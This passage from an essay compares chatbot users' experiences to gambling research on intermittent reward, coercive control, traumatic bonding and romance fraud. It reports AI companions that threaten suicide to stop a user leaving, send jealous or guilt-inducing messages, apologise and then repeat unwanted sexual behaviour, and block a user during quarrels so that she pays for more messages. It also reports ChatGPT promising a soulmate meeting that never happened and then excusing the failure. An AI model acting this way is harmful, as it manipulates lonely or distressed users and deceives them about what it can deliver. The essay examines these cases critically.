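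Researchers still disagree about whether the failures themselves increase persistence. A partial schedule usually delivers fewer rewards per minute, and that alone could make the end of the rewards harder to detect. Experimenters can separate the two explanations by comparing, for example, a 24-second signal that always ends in food with a 12-second signal that ends in food half the time, since both give the same amount of food per second of signal. In *The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials*, Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb concluded that the failures cause the added persistence. But *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* reports that the effect was absent in two mouse experiments that controlled the rate of reward. Brain recordings haven't settled the question. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* describes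 dopamine findings as compatible with both Amsel's and Capaldi's theories and as no replacement for either.

The effect sometimes reverses. It appears most reliably when one group gets constant reward and a different group gets partial reward. When the same individuals experience both, each with its own signal, some experiments find that they give up sooner on the partial one. Lowe, Almér and colleagues (2017), in *Affective–associative two-process theory*, compare an experiment by Svartdal, in which people showed this reversal, with a similar experiment on rats that found the usual effect. Their model reproduces both results, and in it the difference depends on whether the two signals call for different responses or the same one. Chatbot users are more like Svartdal's participants than like separate groups of rats, because they also have friends, family and other apps that reward them at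 different rates. It is therefore risky to predict from the classic effect that an unreliable chatbot will hold people longer than a reliable one.

### How many failures it takes to give up

The calculation below illustrates numerically how hard it is to notice that rewards have ended. It is the author's own and doesn't use experimental data.

Someone initially thinks it equally likely that relief still comes with probability p on each try or that it has stopped altogether. Every try fails if relief has stopped, and a try fails with probability 1 − p if it hasn't, so each failure multiplies the odds that relief still comes by (1 − p). After n failures, the odds are (1 − p)ⁿ to 1. Suppose the person gives up once the odds fall below 1 to 19 (a probability of 5%).

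If relief used to come nine times in ten (p = 0.9), a person gives up after 2 failures, because the odds that relief is still on offer fall to 1 to 10 and then to 1 to 100. If it came one time in five (p = 0.2), giving up takes 14 failures. The chatbot can prolong this by explaining each failure away, saying that the brother has lost his phone or that the soulmate was not ready. If the excuses make failure 95% likely even when relief is still on offer, each failure multiplies the odds by only 0.95, and giving up takes 58 failures, which is more than a year at one promise a week.

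In all three cases, the person gives up after missing about two or three expected rewards (1.8, 2.8 and 2.9). This resembles an explanation of the extinction effect that Lowe and colleagues also describe, in which persistence depends on how many expected rewards have failed to arrive. Someone who expects rewards less often takes more tries to miss the same number, so they persist for longer.

A rat learns its odds only by pressing a lever, but a chatbot can tell a person that delays are normal. An excuse could therefore have much the same effect as a long history of partial reward, even on someone who has never had any relief. ChatGPT told Small it was "absolutely sure" that her soulmate was coming, which made a no-show hard to explain, and she stopped waiting after two of them. That looks like the case with p = 0.9, although one case is weak evidence and she had other reasons for doubt.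 A vaguer promise might have kept her waiting longer.

Real people won't follow the formula closely. Someone who badly wants to believe may start at much better than even odds, and someone who has to drive to a beach each time may give up long before they are 95% sure. The illustration also treats every excuse as believable, but excuses presumably become less believable as they accumulate.

### When the reward is relief

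Relief can act as a reward. In negative reinforcement, a behaviour becomes more likely because something unpleasant ends or eases after it. If a painkiller gets rid of someone's headache, they reach for the painkillers sooner next time. "Negative" means that something is taken away. Negative reinforcement is different from punishment, which makes a behaviour less likely.

Promised relief works through negative reinforcement, because the person is waiting for a distress, lack or uncertainty to end. Both the promised event and the promise itself can bring relief. Suppose the woman with the estranged brother lies awake and asks the chatbot whether he will ever call. The chatbot replies that he will call by Sunday, and she feels better within seconds. Sunday passes without a call, but the relief she felt on reading the promise has already reinforced her asking.

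These two kinds of relief can follow different schedules. The promised event may never happen, even if the promise comforts her every time she asks. Her asking would then be on constant reinforcement, and because of the extinction effect, we would expect her to stop fairly quickly if the chatbot stopped promising. If each broken promise made the next one less comforting, so that only some of them worked, her asking would be closer to a partial schedule. This is inference by analogy, because nobody made promises to the animals and gamblers in these experiments.

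Broken promises can also drive people away. In an experiment by Daly, rats found no food in a place where they had always found it. They then learned a new response whose only reward was escaping that place. Closing the app after another disappointment might be rewarding in the same way. Whether someone stays probably depends partly on which comes first, the relief of leaving or the relief of a fresh promise. A chatbot that answers a complaint with a new date within seconds makes it more likely that the promise comes first.

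Research on gambling gives some reason to expect that unhappy people are more vulnerable. James and colleagues note that theories of problem gambling emphasise escape from low mood. In their experiment, however, players who were more depressed kept betting longer only in the group with frequent wins and short pauses, and the researchers call their explanation for this speculative.

### Near misses

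A promise that almost comes true resembles a near miss in gambling, a loss that looks like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon on a slot machine. Skinner suggested in 1953 that near misses keep people playing. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* quotes his remark that this "costs the owner of the device nothing". If he was right, a chatbot could keep people talking by telling them that a soulmate had set out to meet them and then turned back.

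Kassinove and Schare ran one of the most cited experiments on this effect. Players saw near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins, and then both the wins and the near misses stopped. The 30% group went on for about 10 more spins on average, compared with about 6 and 7 in the other groups. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* still cites the result and explains why 30% should be the ideal rate.

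In *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019) give good reasons to doubt this finding. A few very persistent players can raise the average in such data, and the part of the experiment that measured persistence had no near misses. When Ghezzi and colleagues tried to replicate this and an older study in three experiments, near misses affected persistence in only one, where players persisted most at a near-miss rate of 66%. Another well-known study, by Côté and colleagues, found that people played longer with near misses, but every win in its first phase came directly after one. Players therefore had a real reason to expect a win after a near miss, which they don't have on an ordinary slot machine.

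In Pisklak and colleagues' own tests, pigeons didn't peck reliably more after near misses than after other losses. In the human version, 296 students paid 5 cents a play for a chance to win 40 cents. The 178 who were still playing after 300 rounds went on to a phase without wins, in which some saw extra near misses and others saw extra losses of a different kind. The difference in how long they played was not statistically significant (p = 0.148). But in a last experiment with pigeons, even a signal that had reliably come before food didn't make the birds persist once the food stopped, so this kind of test may be bad at detecting such effects.

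Near misses seem to change how people play. In *The near-miss effect in online slot-machine gambling*, Palmer (2022) found that they made players more motivated to continue, faster between spins and more willing to raise the next bet. Palmer's players also found near misses more pleasant than other losses, although an earlier study had found the opposite. The published version, Palmer, Ferrari and Clark (2024), describes the experiments as preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans in advance. A preregistered replication by Stange and Dixon found that near misses on scratch cards increased the urge to gamble but not the number of cards people bought, according to FORRT's *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour*, an entry in a database of replications.

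The distinction between urge and action also matters for chatbots. A user who says an almost-kept promise made them want to continue is describing an urge, and only their later use can show whether they stayed longer because of it.

### Before calling a chat intermittent reinforcement

To describe a chat as intermittent reinforcement, we need to identify the behaviour, the reward and the rule that connects them, and show that the reward sometimes doesn't follow the behaviour. Bills against variable rewards in chatbots would need the same details to be enforceable.

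Software usually chooses each piece of a model's reply partly at random, so the same message may get a warm answer one evening and a flat one the next. This variation acts as intermittent reinforcement only if warm answers make the user write more and flat ones disappoint them. Someone who wanted a recipe may find both answers equally good.

Many users describe something closer to constant reward. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), which draws on users' stories, calls chatbots' positivity "predictable and resolute" and links it to compulsive use. If that is right, heavy use alone isn't evidence of an intermittent schedule. Some companion apps reportedly add random delays to their replies, but this doesn't make the schedule intermittent as long as every message gets an answer. The delays might still make users more persistent, since animals trained with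 delayed rewards also take longer to give up.

The evidence from humans is too limited to justify filling these gaps with assumptions. *Contrasting effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on differential resistance to change* describes a study by McComas and colleagues with usable data from three participants, two of whom persisted longer where the rewards had been richer. Most of the experiments lasted minutes or hours, and participants played for points or small amounts of money. They didn't depend on the source of the rewards for company. Intermittent abuse, in which cruelty alternates with kindness, involves fear and unequal power as well as irregular rewards, so lever-pressing experiments aren't an adequate model of it.

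Small's soulmate never came, so meeting them could not have been an intermittent reward. Attention, a story about her life and a reason to look forward to something, all of which ChatGPT gave her while she waited, are more likely to have been the reward. As far as the published record shows, she could get these whenever she wrote. The clearest exception came in the car after the beach when, by her account, ChatGPT briefly dropped the Solara voice. One interruption is too little to establish an intermittent schedule, and we cannot tell whether there were others without her full logs.

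## Coercive control and traumatic bonding, and whether they apply to an AI

Researchers on domestic abuse have spent decades trying to explain why people go back to partners who hurt them, and two of their ideas might apply to a chatbot that keeps renewing a promise. Coercive control is a sustained pattern of conduct by which one person dominates another and narrows their freedom. Traumatic bonding is a strong attachment to someone who holds more power and alternates mistreatment with kindness. Because traumatic bonding describes what the victim feels rather than what the abuser does, a chatbot might produce something like the bond without exercising coercive control.

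### Coercive control in research and in law

The American sociologist Evan Stark made the term widely known with his 2007 book *Coercive Control*. Stark argued that police and courts missed most of what happens in abusive relationships because they looked at one assault at a time. In the cases he described, men combined violence with intimidation, isolation and petty rules about what a woman wore, who she phoned and how she spent money. Stark treated this as a crime against liberty, more like kidnapping than assault, because the harm lay mainly in what the woman could no longer do.

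Control of this kind does not always involve violence. In *How Does Barbe-Bleue Subjugate His Wives?*, Duque-Sánchez, Schubert and colleagues (2026) review 31 studies of how men subjugate women and describe many cases without physical violence in which the woman constantly feared upsetting her abuser. He might stop speaking to her until she changes her behaviour, or disapprove of her friends until she stops seeing them. The reviewers ask "How was she prevented from leaving?" instead of the usual question of why she didn't leave.

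England and Wales made controlling or coercive behaviour a crime at the end of 2015. Section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015* applies when someone repeatedly or continuously behaves this way towards a person they are personally connected to, the behaviour has a serious effect on that person, and the abuser knows or ought to know that it will. An effect is serious if the victim fears on at least two occasions that the abuser will use violence, or suffers alarm or distress that substantially disrupts their daily life. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

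Under section 76, a court can convict without finding that anyone feared violence. It can also convict someone who did not realise how their behaviour affected their partner, if a reasonable person with the same information would have realised. The section does not define "controlling" or "coercive". Procedures Online's short guide, *Controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate or family relationship*, describes controlling behaviour as making someone subordinate, for example by isolating them or regulating their day, and coercive behaviour as using threats, humiliation or assaults to punish and frighten. The guide also calls the behaviour "purposeful", a word that section 76 does not use.

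A chatbot user almost certainly falls outside this law. "Personally connected" covers spouses, relatives, people who have a child together, and people who are or have been in an intimate relationship. The definition changed on 5 April 2023, as Odysseos (2023) notes in *Controlling and Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship*, but it still describes ties between people. A chatbot is not a person, and the company that runs it is not the user's partner. The concept of coercive control could still be useful where the offence does not apply.

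### From a fixed cycle to intermittent abuse

In 1979 the psychologist Lenore Walker described abuse as a cycle with three stages, which EBSCO summarises as tension-building, acute battering and loving contrition. The victim notices warning signs in the first stage, but feels hope mostly in the last, when the abuser is sorry and affectionate and promises that the violence will never happen again. A relief cycle follows a similar pattern, with a disappointment instead of violence.

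Some women describe abuse that follows Walker's cycle. *Understanding marital violence*, a study mainly of poor Black women, reports a build-up of insults, a serious attack and then a "honeymoon" in which the man repents and the woman forgives him. But *Co-Occurrence of Violence on the Severity of Abuse in Intimate Relationships* concludes that the cycle has little empirical validity, because violence can also be isolated, stay at the same level or decline.

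Daily records are a better test than memory of whether partner violence follows a cycle. *Using complexity science to examine three dynamic patterns of intimate partner violence* (2016) describes a telephone survey that 200 women in moderately violent relationships answered every day for 12 weeks. The survey was meant to show whether the men's violence was periodic, as it would be in a cycle, or chaotic or random. *Quantitatively demonstrating the complex nature of intimate partner violence* draws on 9,618 daily reports, also from 200 women. The women reported abuse on 39% of days, and only a few of the relationships showed a periodic pattern.

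In 1981, the Canadian psychologists Donald Dutton and Susan Painter proposed a theory of traumatic bonding that does not require the abuse to follow a regular schedule. They argued that a traumatic bond forms when one person has more power than the other and mistreats them intermittently, with kindness in between. The weaker person comes to think less of themselves and to feel that they need the stronger one. When the abuse stops, the relief acts as a reward (negative reinforcement, in learning theory), and it comes from the same person who caused the distress. This matters for chatbots because the distress people bring to them often comes from somewhere else.

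### Attachment after leaving

Dutton and Painter (1993), in *Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships*, tested traumatic bonding theory on 75 women who had recently left abusive partners. Fifty of them had experienced physical violence. Using interviews and questionnaires, the researchers measured how attached each woman still felt to the man, her self-esteem and her trauma symptoms. They compared these with the violence and psychological maltreatment she had suffered, how intermittent the abuse had been, and how power had shifted between the couple. They also recorded her finances, personal history and investment in the relationship, and checked whether she tended to give answers that made her look good. They assessed the women again six months later.

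Attachment had fallen by only about 27%, although the women had stayed out of the relationship. The strongest predictors of attachment were intermittency and changes in the balance of power. Intermittency, differences in power and the total amount of abuse together accounted for 55% of the variance in the women's attachment at six months.

These results fit the theory but don't establish it. The study was correlational, so it could not show that intermittent abuse caused the attachment. The women described the relationship after it had ended, and a woman who misses her former partner may remember more of his good days, which would make the abuse look more intermittent. Everyone in the sample had left, so the women with the strongest bonds may never have entered the study. The study also had no comparison group of women who had left partners who weren't abusive. People can miss an ordinary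 ex for longer than six months, so we can't tell how much of the lingering attachment was due to abuse.

### Attachment without captivity

Many women stay with an abuser because they have children, no money or a well-founded fear of what he would do if they left. In *The Invisible Abuser*, Lesiak and Gelsthorpe (2025) tried to rule out those reasons. They recruited 18 women in the United Kingdom who had suffered repeated abuse and said they had stayed only because of their feelings for the man. All the women were financially independent, and many had lived apart from their abuser. The group included a dentist, a general practitioner and a programmer. None reported threats when the relationship ended. In most cases the man had left, and the woman wanted him back.

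In interviews of two to three hours, the women described partners who were charming and loving at first and later alternated between affection and cruelty. One, called Amelia in the study, said she could not recall a moment of real happiness from her 12-year marriage to a man who had not abused her, but could list a hundred from the abusive relationship. Many compared their feelings to addiction. Three had moved to another city to avoid going back.

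Lesiak and Gelsthorpe conclude that a traumatic bond doesn't require captivity, since these women could have left at any time. They also conclude that research on bonding has neglected the abuser, who in their view creates the attachment deliberately by grooming his partner, trading stories of childhood suffering, and switching between care and cruelty. They call this "attachment weaponisation". This criticism is a little unfair to Dutton and Painter, whose strongest predictors concerned the relationship rather than a defect in the woman. But Dutton and Painter measured how the man's treatment varied, not whether he varied it on purpose.

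Neither does the newer study, at least not directly, because Lesiak and Gelsthorpe inferred the men's strategy from what their former partners said. The advertisement asked for women with strong feelings for an abuser, so the sample includes nobody who was treated similarly and left without regret. All 18 women had also suffered childhood adversity, which might explain some of the attachment, although the researchers see it mainly as a weakness that the men exploited.

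In the University of Cambridge's *Study shows how domestic abusers build 'trauma bonds' with victims*, Lesiak compares the highs and lows of abusive relationships to a slot machine. But it is unclear from the interviews which behaviour the affection rewarded. One woman, Anna, said her partner gave her everything she wanted when she pulled away, which would reward threatening to leave as well as coming back.

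Popular accounts often treat the bond as a form of Stockholm syndrome, a term that comes from a 1973 bank robbery, after which four hostages defended their captors. Evidence for the syndrome is limited. Lesiak and Gelsthorpe cite an estimate that 8% of more than 1,200 hostage and barricade cases in an FBI database showed any features of it. The estimate dates from the late 1990s, and they found no later research updating it. They take the low figure as a sign that captivity and unequal power are not enough to create a bond. The figure is a poor guide to how common traumatic bonding is between partners, though, because most sieges are far shorter than a relationship.

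### Hope after abuse

Abusers' promises can meet most of the conditions for manufactured hope. Kurbatfinski, Letourneau and colleagues (2025), in *Don't You Love Me?*, interviewed 29 people in Alberta, Canada, who had left abusive partners (11 women in rural areas and 18 people from sexual and gender minorities). Six described apologies or empty promises. One man asked what he could do to get his partner to come back, then offered to go to counselling. The relief he offered depended on her returning. Another woman's partner alternated between silence and "massive gifting and attention". In a third case, the former partner emailed two or three weeks after a restraining order expired, asking to be in contact again and to see the recipient's child.

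In the interviews, promises to change tended to come when the other person was about to leave or had already left, so they gave that person a reason to return when they had most reason not to. The interviews can't show how often such promises work, and everyone interviewed had left the relationship by then.

Hope can also come from people who mean well. Zeuschner and Camilleri (2025), in *Insight from Women on the Lived Experience of Their Partners' Referrals*, interviewed nine women in a regional Australian city after police or services had referred their violent partners to a behaviour-change programme. All nine became more hopeful, and one recalled thinking, "There can be a rainbow, can't there?" Zeuschner and Camilleri call this hope baseless. The men had shown no sign that they were willing to change, and the partner of one woman, Janet, had always refused to get help. Most police referrals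 in the state do not lead a man to attend a programme, and the evidence that the programmes work is inconsistent.

Hope still affected what the women did, giving them a strong reason to stay with the man or help him see the children. One of them, Rose, said she had "wasted a year" on hoping, and that friends, the media and community workers had all encouraged her. But she also said that without that year she would not have had her baby, so she did not count it as a pure loss. At least one of the women volunteered for the study because she had found the programme ineffective and wanted to say so, and a study of nine women cannot show how common Rose's experience is.

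The referral also helped end the women's hope, because it gave them something definite to check. When the men came home saying that the group agreed with them, or did not go at all, most of the women concluded that the men would never change. Outsiders helped too, by confirming what a woman already half believed. One nurse was astonished that a man had smashed a window, and an agency rang to get a woman out of the house. Micky Small's two appointments with her soulmate also gave her something definite to check, and her soulmate appeared at neither. Someone who tells nobody about a chatbot's promises would have to judge the result alone.

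### Romance fraud

In a romance fraud, a criminal invents a lover online and then asks the victim for money. This resembles Small's experience more closely than domestic abuse does, because the victim falls in love through text with someone who does not exist and waits to meet them. For *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, Whitty (2013) interviewed 20 victims, whose false relationships had lasted from a couple of months to three years. Those who paid lost between £300 and £240,000.

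Whitty's model, later the most common framework in research on the subject, breaks the fraud into stages. The victim is looking for an ideal partner and finds a profile that seems to fit. The criminal then spends weeks or months building trust, often with a message every morning and a chat every night, before asking for money. If the victim refuses, the criminal goes back to building trust and tries again later. Some criminals also threaten to end the relationship. One victim, Pam, sent money after a break-up and a reconciliation.

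Whitty thinks near wins help explain why victims stay. A victim pays for a plane ticket, then is told that the lover set off but had a car accident on the way to the airport. The victim is led to believe that the meeting almost happened and that one more payment, perhaps for the hospital, will make it possible. One victim, Pam, dressed up and took a £50 taxi to the airport to wait for a man who was supposed to arrive in a wheelchair, on his way to receive a medal. She had told people about the cocktail party that was meant to follow.

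Gambling research gives only weak support to the idea that near misses make people play for longer, so the label is not enough to explain why Pam and others stayed. Whitty also considers sunk costs, where people carry on because they have already paid so much, and cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two beliefs that clash. Either would keep a victim in the fraud even if near misses had no special effect, and interviews held afterwards can't distinguish between these explanations. The victims were not simply careless, since many asked for proof and got forged boarding passes or official letters. Most had heard from a friend or relative that it was a fraud, and some carried on after the police told them so.

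Threats did not always work. A man called Mark, who had paid nothing, left when the messages became aggressive and accused him of not caring. If that is typical of people who are not yet deeply involved, a chatbot that is always kind may hold them longer than an impatient criminal who turns aggressive.

### The argument for applying this to AI

None of these studies involved a chatbot, so applying them to one takes an argument. It goes roughly as follows:

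1. The provider has much more power over the relationship than the user.
2. The system treats the user well at some times and badly at others.
3. The relationship draws the user away from other people.
4. Leaving means losing something that the user badly wants to keep.
5. Under these conditions people form bonds that are hard to break, whoever or whatever is on the other side.
6. So a long relationship with a chatbot can trap someone much as an abusive relationship can.

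The claim that the conditions produce traumatic bonds with any kind of partner has the least support. The evidence for it is correlational and comes from bonds between people. The other claims are easier to compare with how chatbots work.

### Who has the power

Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, argues that a conversation with a companion only looks as if it has two parties. The provider decides how the companion behaves and can change it at any time from outside the conversation. In a friendship, each friend's contributions are their own, and no outsider can rewrite how either friend behaves or replace one of them while the friendship carries on. None of these conditions holds for a companion. When Luka, the company behind Replika, removed sexual role play from the app in February 2023, people found companions they had known for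 months or years "cold" and "distant". They could complain to the companion, but it had not made the decision and could not reverse it.

Outsiders set the terms of many relationships, but a company can also rewrite its AI companion's temperament. Parents decide a nanny's hours and duties, for example, and can dismiss her, but as Lange points out, they can't rewrite her temperament. If they dislike it, they have to hire somebody else. Telling users that a company is in charge doesn't solve the problem. Lange compares the companion to Christian in the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, who woos Roxane with words that Cyrano feeds him. Even if Roxane knew, she could not hold Christian to words that were never his, and she would not be speaking to Cyrano.

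Lange concludes that it is wrong, unless something outweighs it, to design a product that invites the expectations of a personal relationship while keeping this power over it. The user seems to get a commitment, but nobody in the conversation owes them anything. Promised relief fits this description well, because when ChatGPT assured Small that her soulmate was coming, no one in the conversation could keep the promise. By her account, it apologised after the beach but soon spoke as Solara again, so the apology did not bind anyone either. Lange applies a weaker version of the argument to assistants such as ChatGPT, when a provider can foresee that people will use them as companions and does nothing to redirect them.

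That makes the provider like a controlling partner only up to a point. Lange notes that a powerful partner is inside the relationship, where the other person can confront them, while the provider is outside it. A provider can revise millions of conversations with one change and may know nothing about any particular user, whereas an abuser watches one person and adjusts to them. Lange thinks the provider's power does meet a well-known philosophical definition of domination, which requires only the ability to interfere arbitrarily. Coercive control also requires someone to use that ability repeatedly to narrow another person's life.

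### Fear, kindness and cruelty

A chatbot can't hit anyone, and its users rarely have reason to fear it physically, but this alone doesn't rule out the comparison. Section 76 covers serious distress without fear of violence, and the women Lesiak and Gelsthorpe interviewed reported no threats when the relationship ended. *The Battered Woman Syndrome* (Dutton and Painter, 1993), apparently a study of the same group of 75, compared the 50 who had been battered with the 25 who had suffered only emotional abuse and found the main features of the syndrome in both.

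But the emotional abuse in these studies involved humiliation, rages and punishing silences, and the women watched what they said to avoid them. A chatbot that only gives a warm answer one day and a dull one the next does nothing comparable. Some chatbots have sent possessive or threatening messages, which are closer to this abuse, but neither news report on Small describes any such messages.

A broken promise may be a better candidate for the bad treatment. ChatGPT sent Small to a beach where nobody came, which hurt her, and then comforted her. It both caused the distress and relieved it, as in Dutton and Painter's theory. But it did this after one failed meeting, and after the next one she stopped waiting. In other cases the chatbot does not cause the original distress. A woman may already be grieving over her brother's silence when a chatbot starts predicting that he will call, though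 each failed prediction may add to her distress.

### Isolation and the cost of leaving

An abuser may forbid his partner to see her friends. An AI companion can't stop anyone from going out, and many people may turn to one because they are already alone. But isolation can begin without a ban. Duque-Sánchez and colleagues also describe men who create the sense of an ideal love in which no other relationship is necessary. Criminals can crowd out a victim's family without forbidding anything. Judy, one of the people Whitty interviewed, said her children were used to seeing her "buried in the computer" at the hour when her online lover appeared.

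For the analogy with coercive control to hold, the system would have to discourage other relationships, or at least respond to a user's plans with friends in a way that made the user less likely to go. Being available all night isn't enough, even if it crowds out friends, because a demanding job can do that too and we don't usually call it coercion. Constant availability may still do harm for other reasons.

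A chatbot seems to differ most from an abusive partner in how easy it is to leave. A user can delete an app in seconds, without needing a lawyer or a new flat. The usual reply is that the hold is emotional. The women in Lesiak and Gelsthorpe's study support this, because they too could walk away and found it very hard. To leave, Small would have had to give up a woman she believed she had loved through 87 lives. A companion's user may lose a character they have spent a year shaping, with no way to move it elsewhere. Lange adds that Character.AI's terms let the company keep its rights to what users have written, including intimate disclosures, even after they delete their accounts.

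That reply shows that leaving can be painful, but it doesn't address danger. Kurbatfinski and colleagues interviewed 29 people, 13 of whom described stalking. Someone who leaves a violent partner may have to hide where they live, whereas someone who deletes an AI companion might get an email asking them to come back and can block the sender. People who can't bring themselves to quit an app therefore need quite different help from people who aren't safe.

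### Intent, and a term that victims need

In Lesiak and Gelsthorpe's view, bonding is a strategy, which seems a poor fit for a system with no intentions. To apply their view to a chatbot, we would first have to find someone who planned the bond. Dutton and Painter's theory requires unequal power and uneven treatment, but neither has to be deliberate, so a chatbot might produce a bond that no one planned.

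The law offers a middle position, since an abuser is guilty under section 76 if they ought to have known the effect of their behaviour. A similar standard could apply to a provider that has records of every conversation but doesn't look at them. This is only an analogy, because the offence concerns people with a personal connection. Lange goes further, arguing that a provider can wrong its users without malice and without any particular update causing harm. Both arguments help with the question of responsibility, but neither makes an unplanned pattern equivalent to the deliberate domination that Stark described.

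Another worry is that applying the term "coercive control" to AI could weaken it. Victims needed a name for something that police often did not recognise, and legal recognition came slowly. The Secret Barrister (2016), a legal blogger who considered the new offence well-meaning but flawed, reported that only 62 people had been charged in roughly its first eight months. If people start using the same term for an app that sends needy notifications, a jury might take it less seriously when a woman says her husband controlled her.

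Supporters of applying coercive control to chatbots can cite earlier extensions of the concept, but these may not be close precedents. Stark extended it beyond physical assault, and Lesiak and Gelsthorpe want the law to recognise entrapment without confinement. Both extensions still involve a person who dominates and a person who loses freedom, and the chatbot case may lack both. We lose little by using a narrower term, since we can describe a series of unfounded promises as manufactured hope and take the harm seriously without calling it abuse.

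### Which parts carry over

Romance fraud is the closest match to Small's case. Pam and Small each dressed up and waited for someone who existed only in messages. Each had good reason to want the story to be true, and Small's chatbot, like the criminals Whitty describes, gave an excuse that kept the next meeting possible. The comparison doesn't depend on fear or violence. It doesn't extend to motive, because nobody was trying to take Small's money. It also can't extend to what kept either woman involved, because the interviews and news reports don't establish that.

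According to the abuse research, a promise is especially persuasive when it arrives as someone is leaving and depends on their coming back. That pattern would be worth looking for in chatbots, whether or not there is any cruelty. The comparison with abuse also applies to the provider's control over the character, chiefly as a reason to hold the company responsible for the character's promises.

Traumatic bonding should remain a hypothesis for now. It would apply to a system that repeatedly hurt and comforted the same person, and researchers could test it by adapting Dutton and Painter's design. They would interview people who had recently quit an AI companion, ask again six months later how attached they felt, and include people who had quit a steady, unexciting chatbot for comparison. With the users' permission, they could also use chat logs to measure how erratic the treatment had been,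 instead of relying on memory as Dutton and Painter did.

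## Cycles of promised relief seen in companions and assistants

Researchers and journalists have documented every step of a relief cycle, from creating a lack to renewing a failed promise, but they have usually found the steps in different people talking to different chatbots. Most of the evidence on companions comes from one interview study of young adults and one series of experiments about saying goodbye. For assistants, most of it comes from a few users who told reporters what ChatGPT had promised them.

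### Partners that keep asking for reassurance

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI as young adults. Thirteen also shared material from their chat histories. Ten of the relationships were ongoing and six had ended. Some were with characters on companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, and others with assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek.

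Several of these partners created a need in the user by claiming to have one themselves. When a 24-year-old man told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it answered that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what had made it worry, and so went from complaining about his studies to looking after a partner that claimed to be anxious.

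PID12, a 20-year-old woman in the study, had an AI boyfriend on an app called Maoxiang who repeatedly asked whether she really loved him or was only there because he met some need of hers. She swore that she loved him, but "he just wouldn't believe me". In a role play where he was a professor and she was his student, he became fixated on the male student sitting next to her. Each question implied that enough reassurance would settle the matter, but it never did. Relief kept failing to arrive, though he had never clearly promised it. The evidence is her own description, and she did not say how many times this happened.

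The harshest case involved PID8, a 21-year-old woman on Character.AI. Her partner was a user-made character based on someone with a mental illness in a book she didn't know well. He seemed like a gentleman at first, but later he told her she looked like an idiot and ordered her to change her dress before a party. When she wanted to break up, he answered, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She left, but the threat scared her so much that she is afraid to try another AI relationship.

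A suicide threat keeps someone in a relationship through fear and guilt, so it is closer to coercive control than to manufactured hope. The character may also have been following his source material, which would explain some of the jealousy. The threat is still unacceptable, because he used it to stop her from ending the relationship.

The same character also showed something like a small relief cycle. He would turn an ordinary scene, such as making dinner, into a sexual one. She told him to stop, he apologised, and then he did it again. An abusive partner's apology can similarly imply a change that never comes. A simple technical explanation for the chatbot's behaviour is that an apology is a likely reply to "stop" but doesn't change the persona instructions that may have produced the behaviour. PID12's boyfriend was more candid when she made the same complaint. He told her that sexuality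 was part of his nature and carried on.

Chen and Hiniker call such behaviours relationship-based deceptive patterns. They define them as interface features that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users act in the product's interest instead of their own. Older software had these too, such as pop-ups that make people feel guilty for declining an offer. The concept is broader than manufactured hope, since guilt or jealousy can keep a person in a relationship without any promise. The definition also implies that someone designed the behaviour and that the company gained from it. The interviews can't establish either, because users can only describe what a character did.

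### Promises about the future

Some companions made impossible promises. PID10, a 23-year-old woman, asked her AI boyfriend on the app BIMOBIMO whether he would find her if he came into the real world. He said he would find her right away, and she took this as a sign that he probably did love her. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, a second paper from the same interviews, Chen and Hiniker (2026) report that a quarter of the participants said things suggesting that their companion might one day leave the digital world, perhaps to meet them in the afterlife.

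Such hopes have no adequate grounds and no set date. A reunion in the afterlife can't fail on a particular evening, as Micky Small's meetings with her soulmate did, so the system has no occasion to renew the promise. Such a hope could still keep someone attached for years. The figure of a quarter reflects what users believed, though, and some of them may have formed the idea without a chatbot's help.

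PID12 was travelling alone and sent her AI boyfriend a photo of where she was. He told her about a good Hunan restaurant nearby, and she later found it. When she asked how he knew, he said he had eaten there on a business trip. She realised he had made up the trip, but she no longer felt lonely. The model may have recognised the location, or guessed a common kind of restaurant and been lucky. Either way, finding the restaurant gave her some reason to trust his next claim.

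PID16, a 21-year-old woman, had a boyfriend and a companion on Character.AI. While she was visiting her boyfriend's city, the companion sent notifications asking why she was with another person and telling her, "I could be better." The timing resembles that of abusive partners' promises to change, although PID16 was only visiting someone and the companion's promise was vague.

Other comforting messages promised only what the system could deliver. When PID14, a Replika user, said that she wanted to go out and meet people, her companion encouraged her and added that she could always come back to talk, which was true for as long as the app was running. When she logged in again several years later for the study, it told her that it had missed her. That message may well affect a user emotionally, but she had good reason to hope she would find a listener there.

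### A boyfriend who blocked her

PID10's relationship comes closest to a complete sequence. When Chen and Hiniker interviewed her, she had been with her boyfriend on BIMOBIMO for three to six months. By her account, he was supportive most of the time. When she told him that she gave up easily, he said that backing away was a smart way to protect herself, and she began to trust him more and ask for his judgement more often. When her parents opposed her going to a concert, he said that they might not understand how much it meant to her. He promised to stay by her side even if other people didn't understand her.

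When they argued, he would angrily block her, and she had to work to win him back. BIMOBIMO normally gave her a limited number of free messages a day. "When you're arguing, you'll use up your limits really fast," she said, and after that she had to pay for more.

Here the boyfriend both caused the distress and controlled the relief, as in Dutton and Painter's theory of traumatic bonding. The reward was reconciliation, and she had to send messages to get it. If the number of messages varied between quarrels, this would be close to a variable ratio schedule, the kind slot machines use. The provider could also earn money directly from the delay. Of the behavior observed in companion apps so far, this case fits the slot-machine comparison best.

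PID10's experience fits manufactured hope less well, because she had good reason to expect her boyfriend back. They were still together after earlier quarrels, and the software could restore him whenever it produced the right reply. Her hope would have lacked grounds if, for example, he had told her that one more apology would be enough and then demanded another. She doesn't mention such a promise.

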